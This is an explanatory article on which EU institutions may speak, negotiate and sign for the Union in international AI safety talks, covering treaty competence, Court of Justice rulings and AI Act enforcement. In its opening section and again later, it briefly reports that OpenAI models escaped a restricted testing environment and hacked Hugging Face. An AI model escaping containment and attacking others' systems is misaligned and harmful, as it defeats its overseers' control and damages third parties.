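# Who speaks for the European Union in international AI safety talks

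## Which European bodies deal with AI safety, and what does it mean to speak for the Union?

The European Union (EU) is a political and economic union of 27 member states. Its officials and the governments of those states take part in a growing number of international talks on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some of these talks are between heads of government, some are between diplomats at the United Nations, and some are between engineers comparing their methods for testing AI models. The Union has no single AI safety body that could send a delegate to all of them. Several institutions share the work, and they differ considerably in what they may do abroad.

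The talks gained urgency in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, according to New York Times reporting summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, thinks such incidents are often international and likely to recur, so she is seeking global rules through the United Nations and through the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

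### The institutions

The European Commission is the Union's executive. It proposes laws, enforces many of them and runs the Union's administration. National governments choose its members, the commissioners, who are supposed to promote the interests of the Union as a whole. Ursula von der Leyen is its president.

The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", consists of ministers from the national governments, with different ministers meeting for each subject. It negotiates and adopts EU laws together with the Parliament. According to IIEA's *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, the member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, and the presiding country coordinates much of the daily work. Ireland has the presidency in the second half of 2026.

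The European Council is a different body with a confusingly similar name. It brings together the heads of state or government, the Commission president and a president of its own. It sets the Union's general political direction but cannot pass laws, according to *European Union*, an overview on a Greek government site. In November 2026 EU leaders met in Dublin and discussed the benefits and risks of AI with Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Euronews reports in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Hinton went to Dublin, and campaigners for stricter rules write to the European Council, because its members can change the Union's aims. In one open letter that month, summarised by Uuk, campaigners urged the leaders to back a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

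Voters elect the European Parliament directly. Its members help make EU laws and press the other institutions on foreign affairs. In a debate in Strasbourg in October 2026, the German member Sergey Lagodinsky called for an AI treaty modelled on arms control that would include the United States and China. Axel Voss, also from Germany, called for inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) found broad support in the chamber for international cooperation but much less agreement about regulation at home.

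Finally, the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, who is also a vice-president of the Commission, conducts the common foreign and security policy together with the member states. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, works for the High Representative and has delegations throughout the world, as the European Union's *Set-up and location* sets out. The delegations do much the same job as embassies.

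### What the AI Act regulates

The main European law on AI is the AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024 that the Parliament and the Council amended in 2026. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and national parliaments don't have to turn it into national law first. The Act bans certain AI practices outright. It imposes heavy duties on the makers and some users of "high-risk" systems, which include certain tools for law enforcement. It also sets lighter transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. Its rules for developers of general-purpose AI models bear most directly on international safety talks.

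The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks, according to Steptoe's *The EU AI Office is established*. Large language models are the familiar example. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, which a developer has adjusted in training, and the code that runs it. An AI system is the product that someone builds around a model by adding an interface, instructions, filters and connections to data or other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. A single model may be used in thousands of systems, most of them made by companies that had no part in training it.

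The difference affects who supervises what. Suppose a European software firm builds a tool for police analysts on top of an American developer's language model. Broadly, the Commission supervises the model and a national regulator supervises the tool. If the tool does something dangerous, the fault may lie in the model, in what the software firm added or in the way the two interact, so it is unclear at first which regulator should handle the case. A similar question arises within the Commission over ChatGPT, which a separate EU law on online services also covers. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that the online-services law fits risks from the product's design and use, but that only the AI Act covers how the model is built and trained. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

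### Regulators, advisers and testers

The AI Office is the team that deals with AI models. Despite its name, it is part of the Commission, inside the department for digital policy. The Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which specifies in a footnote that the AI Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. The AI Act also treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, under a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*. The AI Office therefore has no legal personality, so it cannot hold rights or take on obligations of its own.

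The AI Office is not large. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives a staff of more than 125 in six units, with two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Only one unit deals with AI safety, and it has about 40 people, according to a New York Times figure that Uuk cites. The other units work on areas such as robotics, health and the spread of AI through the economy.

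The EU has no separate agency for AI safety. It does have a European Medicines Agency and an aviation safety agency, each a legal person with its own director and management board. People outside Europe who look for the EU's counterpart to a national AI safety institute usually end up at the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and the governments and helps to coordinate the national authorities. According to the European Commission, it also advises the member states on international AI partnerships. The AI Office acts as its secretariat and attends its meetings. Ireland, as holder of the Council presidency, chaired the tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the members endorsed new rules there under which they will elect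 a chair for two years. A two-year chair could become well known abroad, which a six-month chair hardly can, but the Board would remain an advisory body. Two further groups, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum of companies and civil society organisations, also give advice and represent no government.

Each of the 27 member states must name national authorities to apply and enforce the AI Act on its territory, and may divide the job among several. Many are existing bodies with other duties, such as the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates Germany's telecommunications and energy networks. Its overview of the Act, *Governance*, lists the AI Office as a body with monitoring and enforcement powers and the AI Board as one that advises and assists. The European Commission stated in its decision founding the AI Office that creating the office should not affect the powers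 of these national authorities.

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known, and among the EU member states, France set one up in 2025. Institutes and regulators differ in what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to press reports collected by Uuk. An institute could ask the same questions, but under the AI Act a developer that refuses to answer the Commission may eventually face a compulsory evaluation, a fine or the removal of its model from the European market.

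Institutes depend much more on goodwill. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), for example, the developers who signed undertook to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed the declaration on 9 November 2026. Goodwill has advantages too, since a company may be more willing to show an early model to a tester who cannot fine it.

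The AI Office develops tests and benchmarks for models, as an AI safety institute would, and also investigates developers for breaches of the law. This makes it an unusual member of the international network of AI safety institutes and similar offices that governments launched in November 2024 (the Network). The Network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Paris text.

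### Four ways of speaking for the Union

Representatives of the European Union abroad do at least four different things, and a person who is allowed to do one of them is often not allowed to do another.

An EU delegate can simply attend a meeting, hearing what others plan and meeting the people who matter without committing anyone. Soares reports that Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, gave the Parliament a list of forums where the EU discusses AI with others: the G7, the G20, the UN's AI summits, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the Network (under an older-sounding name). In several of these, the EU's delegate sits beside delegates from member states. France, Germany and Italy, for example, are members of the G7 in their own right.

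Stating a position goes further, because listeners will take the words as the Union's own. On 17 June 2026, von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, that the United States and the EU should be strong partners in AI. American authorities had just made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds, and she argued that the US and Europe shared an interest in safe access to the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

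It is not always clear whose position a speaker is stating. In September 2026 leaders from several continents called for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists von der Leyen and the leaders of eight member states among its signatories: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The leaders of the other 19 are not listed. France had still not signed when the Dutch government released the text a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A reader in Washington or Beijing could not tell from the list whether von der Leyen's name meant that the whole Union agreed, or only the Commission and the governments that had signed with it.

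Negotiating means working on a common text with authority to trade concessions. The clearest AI case is the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU. The Commission negotiated that treaty for the Union after the Council of the EU gave it a negotiating mandate, an authorisation to open talks. This differs in kind from giving a speech at Evian, because a negotiator has to know which concessions the people at home will accept, and the other side has to believe that the negotiator knows.

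The Commission signed the Council of Europe convention on the Union's behalf in September 2024. A treaty of this kind binds a signatory only after the signatory has completed its own approval procedure and the treaty has entered into force. Many AI texts never become legally binding. The Paris declaration, for example, is a non-binding statement of intentions. The only EU member states to sign it were Finland, France and the Netherlands, and no EU institution did. The signatories promised, among other things, a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, so these three governments made promises on a subject that the Commission, which supervises such models in the EU, largely handles for them.

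The reverse case is harder, because a promise that the Commission makes abroad may depend at home on 27 sets of authorities that it does not command. One demand in the September call was that governments and regional organisations should share reports of serious safety incidents. If the Commission made this a firm promise to other countries, the AI Office could itself gather reports of incidents that a developer traces to its model. But a failure in a hospital's diagnostic system or a police force's software would normally be reported first to a national authority in the country where the harm occurred. That authority has its own staff, budget and secrecy rules, and it takes no orders from the AI Office.

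## Who may negotiate and sign for the Union under its treaties?

The Commission needs legal power to make a firm promise to another country, and the EU's two founding treaties, which have equal legal value, allocate that power. The Treaty on European Union (2020 consolidated version), or TEU, mostly describes the institutions and foreign policy. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2020 consolidated version), or TFEU, sets out the Union's powers field by field and the procedure for international agreements. Neither treaty mentions AI, so the general rules apply. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has settled many of the details, often in cases one EU institution brought against another.

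A lawyer working out who may act for the Union in a given set of AI talks has to establish whether the power belongs to the Union or the member states, who decides the Union's position, who presents it abroad, and which powers the national governments have kept.

### Whose power is it?

The Union has only the legal powers, or "competences", that the member states gave it in the treaties, and the states keep the rest.

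In a field of exclusive competence, only the Union may legislate and make binding international agreements, unless it authorises the member states to do so. Article 3(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists five such fields, including trade policy, the customs union and competition rules for the internal market, but not AI. The AI Act rests mainly on the Union's power over the internal market, which is a shared competence, meaning that member states may act to the extent that the Union has not.

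The Union can also gain exclusive power to make an agreement in a field that started out as shared. Article 3(2) TFEU sets out three grounds for this: an EU legislative act provides for the agreement, the Union needs the agreement to use one of its internal powers, or the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The last ground matters most for AI, because the AI Act is now a large body of common rules. That ground comes from *Judgment of the Court of Justice, AETR, Case 22/70* (1971), a case about lorry drivers that English-speaking lawyers call ERTA.

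In 1962 five of the six member states of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, signed a European agreement on the work of crews in international road transport. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969 the Community adopted its own regulation on drivers' driving and rest times. A year later the Council decided that the six governments would finish the negotiations and join the agreement themselves, with the country holding the presidency as their spokesman. The Commission challenged this in court, arguing that once the regulation was in force, only the Community could negotiate and conclude such an agreement.

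The judges accepted the principle, holding that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may not, individually or together, take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. Separate action would endanger the unity of the common market and the uniform application of Community law.

The Commission nevertheless lost the case. Much of the negotiating had taken place before the regulation existed, and telling the other countries so late that they faced a different partner might have wrecked the talks. The Commission had also made no formal proposal to take over. The judges therefore treated the six governments as having acted on the Community's behalf. The governments kept their agreement, but the principle has limited them ever since. De Baere and Koutrakos explain in their study of the Court's external relations case law that the Union later wrote the doctrine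 of implied powers into the TFEU.

Suppose five member states now wanted a treaty with Canada requiring developers to pass a government test before releasing a powerful model. The AI Act already regulates what developers of such models must do in Europe, so the treaty would very probably affect common rules, in which case the five could not sign it by themselves. A non-binding declaration is different, because Article 3(2) concerns international agreements, and the Court uses "agreement" to mean an undertaking with binding force. On its face, the ERTA rule therefore did not prevent Finland, France and the Netherlands from signing the Paris declaration in November 2026.

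Cases in between are harder. In later judgments the Court has asked whether EU rules already largely cover the area that an agreement deals with, and the answer depends on how broadly one defines that area. The AI Act covers a lot of "the safety of general-purpose AI models", but it may cover little of "the exchange of test results between public bodies". Governments that want to keep their freedom abroad can point to the EU's *Protocol (No 25) on the exercise of shared competence*, which provides that when the Union acts in a shared field, it occupies only the elements that its act governs. But the protocol refers to Article 2(2) TFEU, the general rule on shared competence, and not to Article 3(2), so it only weakly supports a government that wants to sign a binding AI treaty on its own.

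Where an agreement goes beyond the Union's exclusive powers, the Union and its member states usually both become parties to it, in what is called a mixed agreement. This avoids a dispute over competence, but every national government has to complete its own approval procedure, which can take years.

### Who decides what the Union wants?

Article 16 TEU makes the Council responsible for policy-making. Its foreign affairs formation works out the Union's external action within guidelines from the European Council. Article 218 TFEU sets out the steps for making binding agreements.

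The Commission first recommends that the Union open talks. The Council decides whether to authorise them, and may give the negotiator instructions and appoint a special committee of national officials for the negotiator to consult. After the talks, the Council decides whether the Union should sign. It must then get the European Parliament's consent if the agreement covers a field where the Parliament and the Council legislate together by the ordinary procedure, as they did for the AI Act. Finally, the Council concludes the agreement, which means it formally decides that the Union accepts the agreement as binding.

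The Council normally acts by qualified majority, which requires the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. Blocking a decision takes at least four governments, so a single reluctant country can't stop an ordinary AI treaty. A member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask the Court for an opinion on whether a planned treaty is lawful. A negative opinion stops the treaty from entering into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the EU treaties.

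The Commission has gone to court over how closely the Council may control it as negotiator. Delgado Casteleiro (2015) describes its challenge to the instructions it received for talks with Australia on linking the two sides' emissions trading systems, including those on the role of the special committee. *Who You Gonna Call* (2024), an article in the journal European Papers, reports that the Court kept the roles distinct, with the Council setting guidelines and the Commission negotiating.

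Article 218(9) applies when a treaty has created a body that can take decisions with legal effects, such as a conference of its parties. The Council adopts the position that the Union will take in that body. This rule wouldn't cover most current AI safety meetings. The Network of AI safety institutes, for instance, is not a treaty body, and its joint statements are not binding.

The Commission lost two leading cases over texts it had signed without the Council's approval, one a binding agreement and the other non-binding. The binding agreement is a close parallel for AI regulators. Leon Brittan, the Commission's vice-president, signed it in Washington in September 1991 with the US Attorney General and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The two sides' competition authorities would tell each other about cases that affected the other side's important interests, exchange information and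 coordinate their enforcement. Each side could also ask the other to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory. France sued, with the support of Spain and the Netherlands.

In the resulting case, *Judgment of the Court of Justice, France v Commission, case C-327/91* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1994), the Commission called the text an administrative agreement, whose breach would lead only to its termination. It pointed out that one clause ruled out any change to either side's laws, and it relied on the institutions' past practice. It also argued that because it enforced competition law inside the Community, it could arrange cooperation with its American counterparts.

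The judges rejected all of this. The agreement's wording showed that it was intended to have legal effects. Only the Community, which had legal personality, could bind itself to another country, so it could be liable if the Commission failed to honour the agreement. The treaty gave the Council the power to conclude such agreements, and neither practice nor the Commission's enforcement powers at home could change that. The Court declared the Commission's act void. The Independent reported the next day that Brussels officials were fairly confident of reviving the agreement. Its content had never been the main problem, and in 1995 the Council and the Commission approved it together.

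The non-binding text concerned a financial contribution from Switzerland, which has access to much of the EU's internal market without being a member. After the Union admitted ten countries in 2004, Switzerland agreed to contribute a billion Swiss francs towards reducing economic and social disparities in those countries. The Swiss said that they could not make a binding agreement, so the two sides used a memorandum of understanding, which the Council presidency and the Commission both signed in 2006. When Croatia was about to join, the Council invited the Commission to hold talks on a further payment. The Commission negotiated 45 million francs over five years, and in November 2013 two of its members signed an addendum for the Union, although national governments had objected only weeks before.

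The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Council v Commission* (2016) arose from this signature. Everyone agreed that the addendum created no legal duties and that Article 218 therefore did not apply. The Council did not object to the deal's substance. The Commission argued, reasonably, that the Council had already decided what it wanted, that the addendum matched that decision, and that signing was just a way of representing the Union abroad. It cited an earlier ruling on chemicals in which the Court had held that a common position need not take any specific form.

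The Council won, with ten member states intervening in its support. The judges held that signing even a non-binding text means deciding whether the final result serves the Union's interests. That cannot be decided before negotiations, when nobody knows what the text will contain. An invitation to negotiate is therefore not permission to sign, even if the negotiator delivers exactly what the Council wanted. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, to protect relations with Switzerland. The Court did not rule on the Council's second complaint, that the Commission had acted disloyally, so it remains open whether signing over the governments' objections also breached the duty to cooperate.

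### Who speaks, and who signs?

The Commission has a much stronger claim to deliver the Union's message. It ensures the Union's external representation under Article 17(1) TEU, except in the common foreign and security policy and other cases the treaties provide for.

The Council had long chosen who signed treaties for the Union. It often chose the ambassador to the EU from the country holding the Council presidency, but practice varied. When the Council authorised the signing of a fisheries protocol with Gabon in 2021, it chose Portugal's ambassador as signatory, although the Commission had asked to name the signatory itself. According to an order of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the case, the Commission then challenged the Council's whole practice as an infringement of the Commission's right to represent the Union.

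Article 218 governs the Union's internal decisions but, as *Breaking a Tradition*, another commentary in European Papers, points out, leaves open who performs the signing. The Council argued that signing simply continued its own decision to authorise. In Commission v Council (C-551/21, April 2024), the Court separated the two acts. The Council decides whether the Union signs. Outside foreign and security policy, the Commission then arranges the signature, which includes issuing the "full powers", the document that shows the other side who may sign. The Council's earlier practice, however consistent, could not change the treaties. The Council's *Case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2024) reproduces the main passages of the judgment for national officials.

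The Commission may not use this role to delay an agreement it dislikes. It must have the text signed as soon as possible, in a setting that fits the agreement's importance. If circumstances change fundamentally, it must go back to the Council. The Court annulled the choice of the Portuguese ambassador but left the signature valid. Four days before the judgment, a commissioner and Belgium's justice minister both signed an agreement with Armenia for the Union.

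The institutions have similar disputes over other kinds of representation. In one case, described in a note by CEJE (2024), the European law centre at the University of Geneva, the Court let the Commission submit written observations for the Union to an international court on its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) also dealt with a dispute over who sends papers to the International Maritime Organization.

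*Who You Gonna Call* welcomes the Gabon ruling as a step towards making it clear to other countries which European to contact, as the Union's last major treaty reform, in force since 2009, was supposed to do. That seems right for treaties. But the ruling gives the Commission no more say over their content, because the Commission still needs the Council's authorisation before it can arrange any signature.

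Under the separate rules for foreign and security policy, the High Representative represents the Union, conducts political dialogue with other countries and states the Union's position at international conferences. The president of the European Council represents it at the level of heads of state or government. Decisions in this area normally require unanimity, and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over them.

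The division between the Commission and the High Representative may become awkward for AI. Talks on testing commercial models fall to the Commission, and talks on autonomous weapons mostly to the High Representative. Sergey Lagodinsky's proposal for an AI treaty modelled on arms control could cover both areas. Under Article 218(3), the negotiator depends on whether an agreement relates "exclusively or principally" to foreign and security policy. If the treaty were classified that way, each of the 27 governments would normally have a veto, so the institutions would have strong reasons to dispute its main purpose.

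### What do the member states keep?

Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Intelligence agencies and armed forces can therefore discuss AI threats with foreign partners without letting the Commission take over the talks. The AI Office may see a model as a commercial product while a national security service sees it as a possible cyberweapon. The Court has held in telecoms data cases that a government cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security, but it has not decided when national security would exempt tests of AI models from it.

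Member states also keep a good deal of freedom in research. Article 4(3) TFEU allows the Union to run research programmes, but not in a way that prevents member states from exercising their own powers. A national institute that studies how models fail can therefore work with foreign colleagues, even if the AI Office studies the same thing. It is less clear whether a test remains research once a regulator intends to use the result against a developer.

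Member states have a duty of sincere cooperation with the Union, even when they exercise powers they have kept. Under Article 4(3) TEU, the Union and the member states must assist each other, and the states must refrain from measures that could jeopardise the Union's objectives. Under Article 13(2), the Union's institutions must also cooperate sincerely with each other.

*Commission v Hungary* (2026), before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned Hungary's position and vote against the agreed EU position on the classification of cannabis under the UN drug conventions. The Commission brought proceedings over both sincere cooperation and the Union's exclusive competence. Hungary's defence included a plea that the EU position was illegal, which the Court treated as inadmissible. A government that thinks a common position is unlawful would therefore do better to challenge it in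 court in good time than to vote against it and plead illegality later.

The duty of sincere cooperation can matter even where the ERTA rule does not apply. Suppose the Council had agreed that the Union would seek one common set of tests for frontier models. A member state that publicly backed a rival set would take on no legal obligation, but it might well undermine the Union's negotiators. Such harm is much harder to identify when the Council has not agreed a position. It is unclear how far a member state must hold back while the Union is still deciding, and AI may produce many such cases because the talks often move faster than the Council.

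### In whose name?

EU diplomats may argue about the first line of a statement even when they agree on what it should say. Britain, then a member state, objected to statements at the United Nations that seemed to present national powers as the Union's. Bruxelles2's *End of the trench warfare between the British and the EU* (2011) describes the compromise that ministers reached on 22 October 2011. The Council of the European Union's *EU Statements in multilateral organisations* (2011) contains the resulting rules.

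The Union may make a statement only where it is competent and has an agreed position. If the statement concerns only the Union's own actions or responsibilities, the speaker makes it "on behalf of the European Union". If it sets out a position that the Union and the member states share, the speaker adds "and its Member States". If the member states ask an EU representative to speak on a matter within national powers, the representative speaks only on their behalf. By default, an EU representative speaks from behind an EU nameplate unless the forum's rules prevent this, and member states may add to the statement. Disputes that diplomats can't settle locally may go to the national ambassadors in Brussels.

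These formulas are contentious because choosing one means deciding who has competence over the subject. Using "the European Union" alone suggests that the Union does, and member state governments worry that repeated use will make this look settled. The Commission worries that adding the member states can make a subject look shared when EU law already governs it. The 2011 text includes a disclaimer, meant to reassure both sides, that statements do not change the distribution of powers. The disclaimer was hardly necessary in strict law, because the Court has repeatedly held that practice cannot override the treaties, but foreign governments mostly learn whom to contact from practice rather than from EU case law.

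The rules would allow a statement in the Union's name about the Commission's supervision of general-purpose AI models. A statement about European efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks would have to mention the member states, because they do much of that work. Von der Leyen and the leaders of eight member states signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, which fits none of the formulas. The rules also cover statements in "multilateral organisations", and it is debatable whether a loose network of testing institutes counts as one.

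### A memorandum on joint model testing

If the AI Office and a foreign AI safety institute drafted a memorandum on testing models together, the Commission or the Union would be responsible for it, even if it carried the AI Office's name, because the AI Office has no legal personality. Who must approve the memorandum would depend on its contents.

In the mildest version, the two teams agree on a technical exchange in which they compare their methods for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, run the same public benchmark and discuss why their scores differ. Neither side promises to adopt a safety threshold or to act on a result. The Commission can probably approve this internally, as part of its ordinary executive and management work. Even France, when it challenged the competition agreement, accepted that the Commission's powers might extend to administrative or working agreements,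 such as those setting up relations with UN bodies. The Court did not rule on how far those powers extend.

The Council's lawyers take a stricter view. *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), a Council of the European Union note they wrote after the Swiss judgment, argues that the judgment applies to every non-binding instrument whose content involves the Union, even if it presents a mere "service" as the party. On that view, calling the memorandum an AI Office document would not exempt it from the judgment. The Commission could still argue that an exchange of laboratory methods does not commit the Union to anything. The safest course would be to show the draft to the Council and see whether any government objects.

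Now suppose the draft includes a non-binding policy commitment, in which the two sides state that they intend to test every model above a certain capability level before its release and to treat the same results as a reason for concern. The Council must see the finished text and then approve the signature. An earlier instruction to talk to the foreign institute would not be enough. According to the Council's lawyers, the Council must also authorise the talks at the outset, including the choice of partner and the subjects. The Parliament's consent is not necessary, because Article 218 does not apply. After approval, the Commission would presumably arrange the signature. The Gabon judgment concerned a binding agreement, but *Who You Gonna Call* interprets its reasoning as covering non-binding ones too.

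The Commission could argue that the Swiss case is different because a testing memorandum may involve no money. The Court stressed that the amount of money and the length of the commitment were essential matters of policy, and it referred to a non-binding agreement "such as the agreement at issue". The Council's lawyers read the judgment as making every signature of a non-binding text an act of policy "always and in itself", which goes further than the Court's words. The Council still has the better argument for this version of the memorandum, because a promise about which models to test and what to worry about in the results requires someone to weigh the Union's interests at least as much as a promise of 45 million francs does. The Council's argument is much weaker for the technical exchange.

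In the third version, each side must send the other its test results within 30 days, which is a binding duty even if the document is titled a "memorandum". The competition agreement is the obvious precedent. The AI Office's power to investigate developers in Europe does not give the Commission power to conclude a treaty about those investigations. The full Article 218 procedure applies: the Commission makes a recommendation, the Council authorises negotiation and then signing, the Parliament very probably has to consent, and the Council concludes the agreement. This is slow for a field in which tests can go out of date within months. However, under Article 218(7) the Council may let the negotiator approve later changes if the agreement provides for a simplified procedure, so the parties could put the list of tests in an annex and update it that way.

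Under Article 216(2) TFEU, such an agreement would bind the member states as well as the EU institutions, even if only the Union had signed it. Its drafters would therefore have to specify whose results the 30-day duty covers. If it covers only tests that the AI Office runs under the AI Act, the Union can probably conclude the agreement alone. If it also covers results from national research institutes, some governments would press for a mixed agreement and resist any wording that covered their security services. A national institute that wanted to accept the same duty on its own would need a legal opinion first, because the ERTA rule might forbid its government to sign if the institute's results fed into the enforcement of the AI Act.

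## What does the AI Act give to the AI Office, the AI Board and national regulators?

The Commission can promise another country only information that it has or can obtain. The AI Act determines which European body collects which information, so it also largely determines whom a foreign government should contact about a particular AI product.

### The AI Office's job abroad

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, before the Act became law. The decision describes a structure with "a global vocation" but gives it modest international tasks. Under Article 7, the Office is to "contribute to international cooperation on AI by the Commission". Its staff are to promote the Union's approach to trustworthy AI, take part in cooperation on regulation and governance, and help carry out international agreements, including by supporting the member states. Another clause says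 this work should be coordinated with the member states and in line with existing Union positions. An AI Office official may therefore explain a European position abroad but isn't supposed to create one.

The AI Office follows the annual management plan of its parent department, DG CONNECT. A foreign partner who wants a decision from the Office deals with a hierarchy that runs through a director-general to Virkkunen and, on important matters, to all the commissioners.

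The preamble to the decision preserves the functions of national authorities, other Commission departments and, in foreign and security policy, the European External Action Service, so the AI Office does not take them over. The trade department still negotiates AI clauses in trade agreements, and the External Action Service still handles military AI. A preamble creates no powers by itself, but these bodies already had theirs under the treaties and other laws.

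Lawmakers could have chosen a different design. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared keeping the work inside the Commission, giving it to an arm's-length agency, and combining the two. They preferred the combination as the most robust. They were concerned with enforcement within Europe, but the choice also matters abroad, because lawmakers could have given an agency legal personality and a director able to make working arrangements in its own name. The Union kept the work inside the Commission and gave the Commission more of it in 2026.

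### Exclusive power over models

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office. National regulators may ask the Commission to use these powers when they need help with their own cases.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train a model. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation this way. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Novelli and colleagues already thought in 2024 that the threshold was quickly becoming outdated, because smaller models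 were becoming more capable.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and it still prefers to start with these, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If dialogue fails, the AI Office can demand information, require access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or have the model taken off the European market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

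The word "exclusive" in Article 88 refers to who may enforce one chapter of an EU law, not to exclusive competence under the treaties. The article's text on ai-act-law.eu expressly preserves "the division of competences between Member States and the Union". Whatever the ERTA rule means for binding treaties, Article 88 doesn't stop a French or German institute from testing a model for research, or a minister from discussing the results in Washington.

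The AI Office also has a limited view of models before they reach the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Enforcement over the July attack on Hugging Face was therefore unclear, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office would have been the right contact for a foreign government that week, but its officials might have known no more about the attack than that government did.

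### What the 2026 amendment moved

National regulators enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, moved supervision of some of these systems to the AI Office. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a product when the same company developed both the product and the model inside it. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such products, including when the model comes from another company in the same group.

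The amendment also makes the AI Office responsible for any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so the AI Office is now responsible for it on both grounds. These changes took effect on 2 August 2026, as did the enforcement powers over models.

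National regulators still supervise several kinds of AI product made by the developer of the underlying model. These include products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as machinery and medical devices; AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice; and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The European Parliament and Council justify this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on the grounds that some of these areas already have specialised supervisors. National regulators also supervise hospitals and employers that only use an AI product, even when the AI Office supervises the company that made it.

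If a high-risk product that moved to the AI Office's supervision causes a serious incident, the provider now reports it to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the regulator in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. A national regulator that suspects a breach involving any product that moved can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The Office must also notify the regulator responsible for the market concerned before it bans or withdraws such a product.

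The AI Office still depends on national regulators for help, including with inspections on their territory, but they are legally required to give it. If the Commission promises another country an investigation into one of these products, it can start one itself and require the national authorities to assist. It has no comparable power to open a case against a product that the Act leaves to a national regulator, so it is a less reliable partner on those products.

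Most AI products are probably in that second group, since most companies build on somebody else's model. For these, a foreign government has to find the right authority in the right country, which has not been easy. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and those with several had to choose one as a single point of contact. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* cites the Parliament's research service as finding that only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study published in October 2025, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline, and that plans for supervising products tended to split the work among many bodies.

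### Forty people for the hardest models

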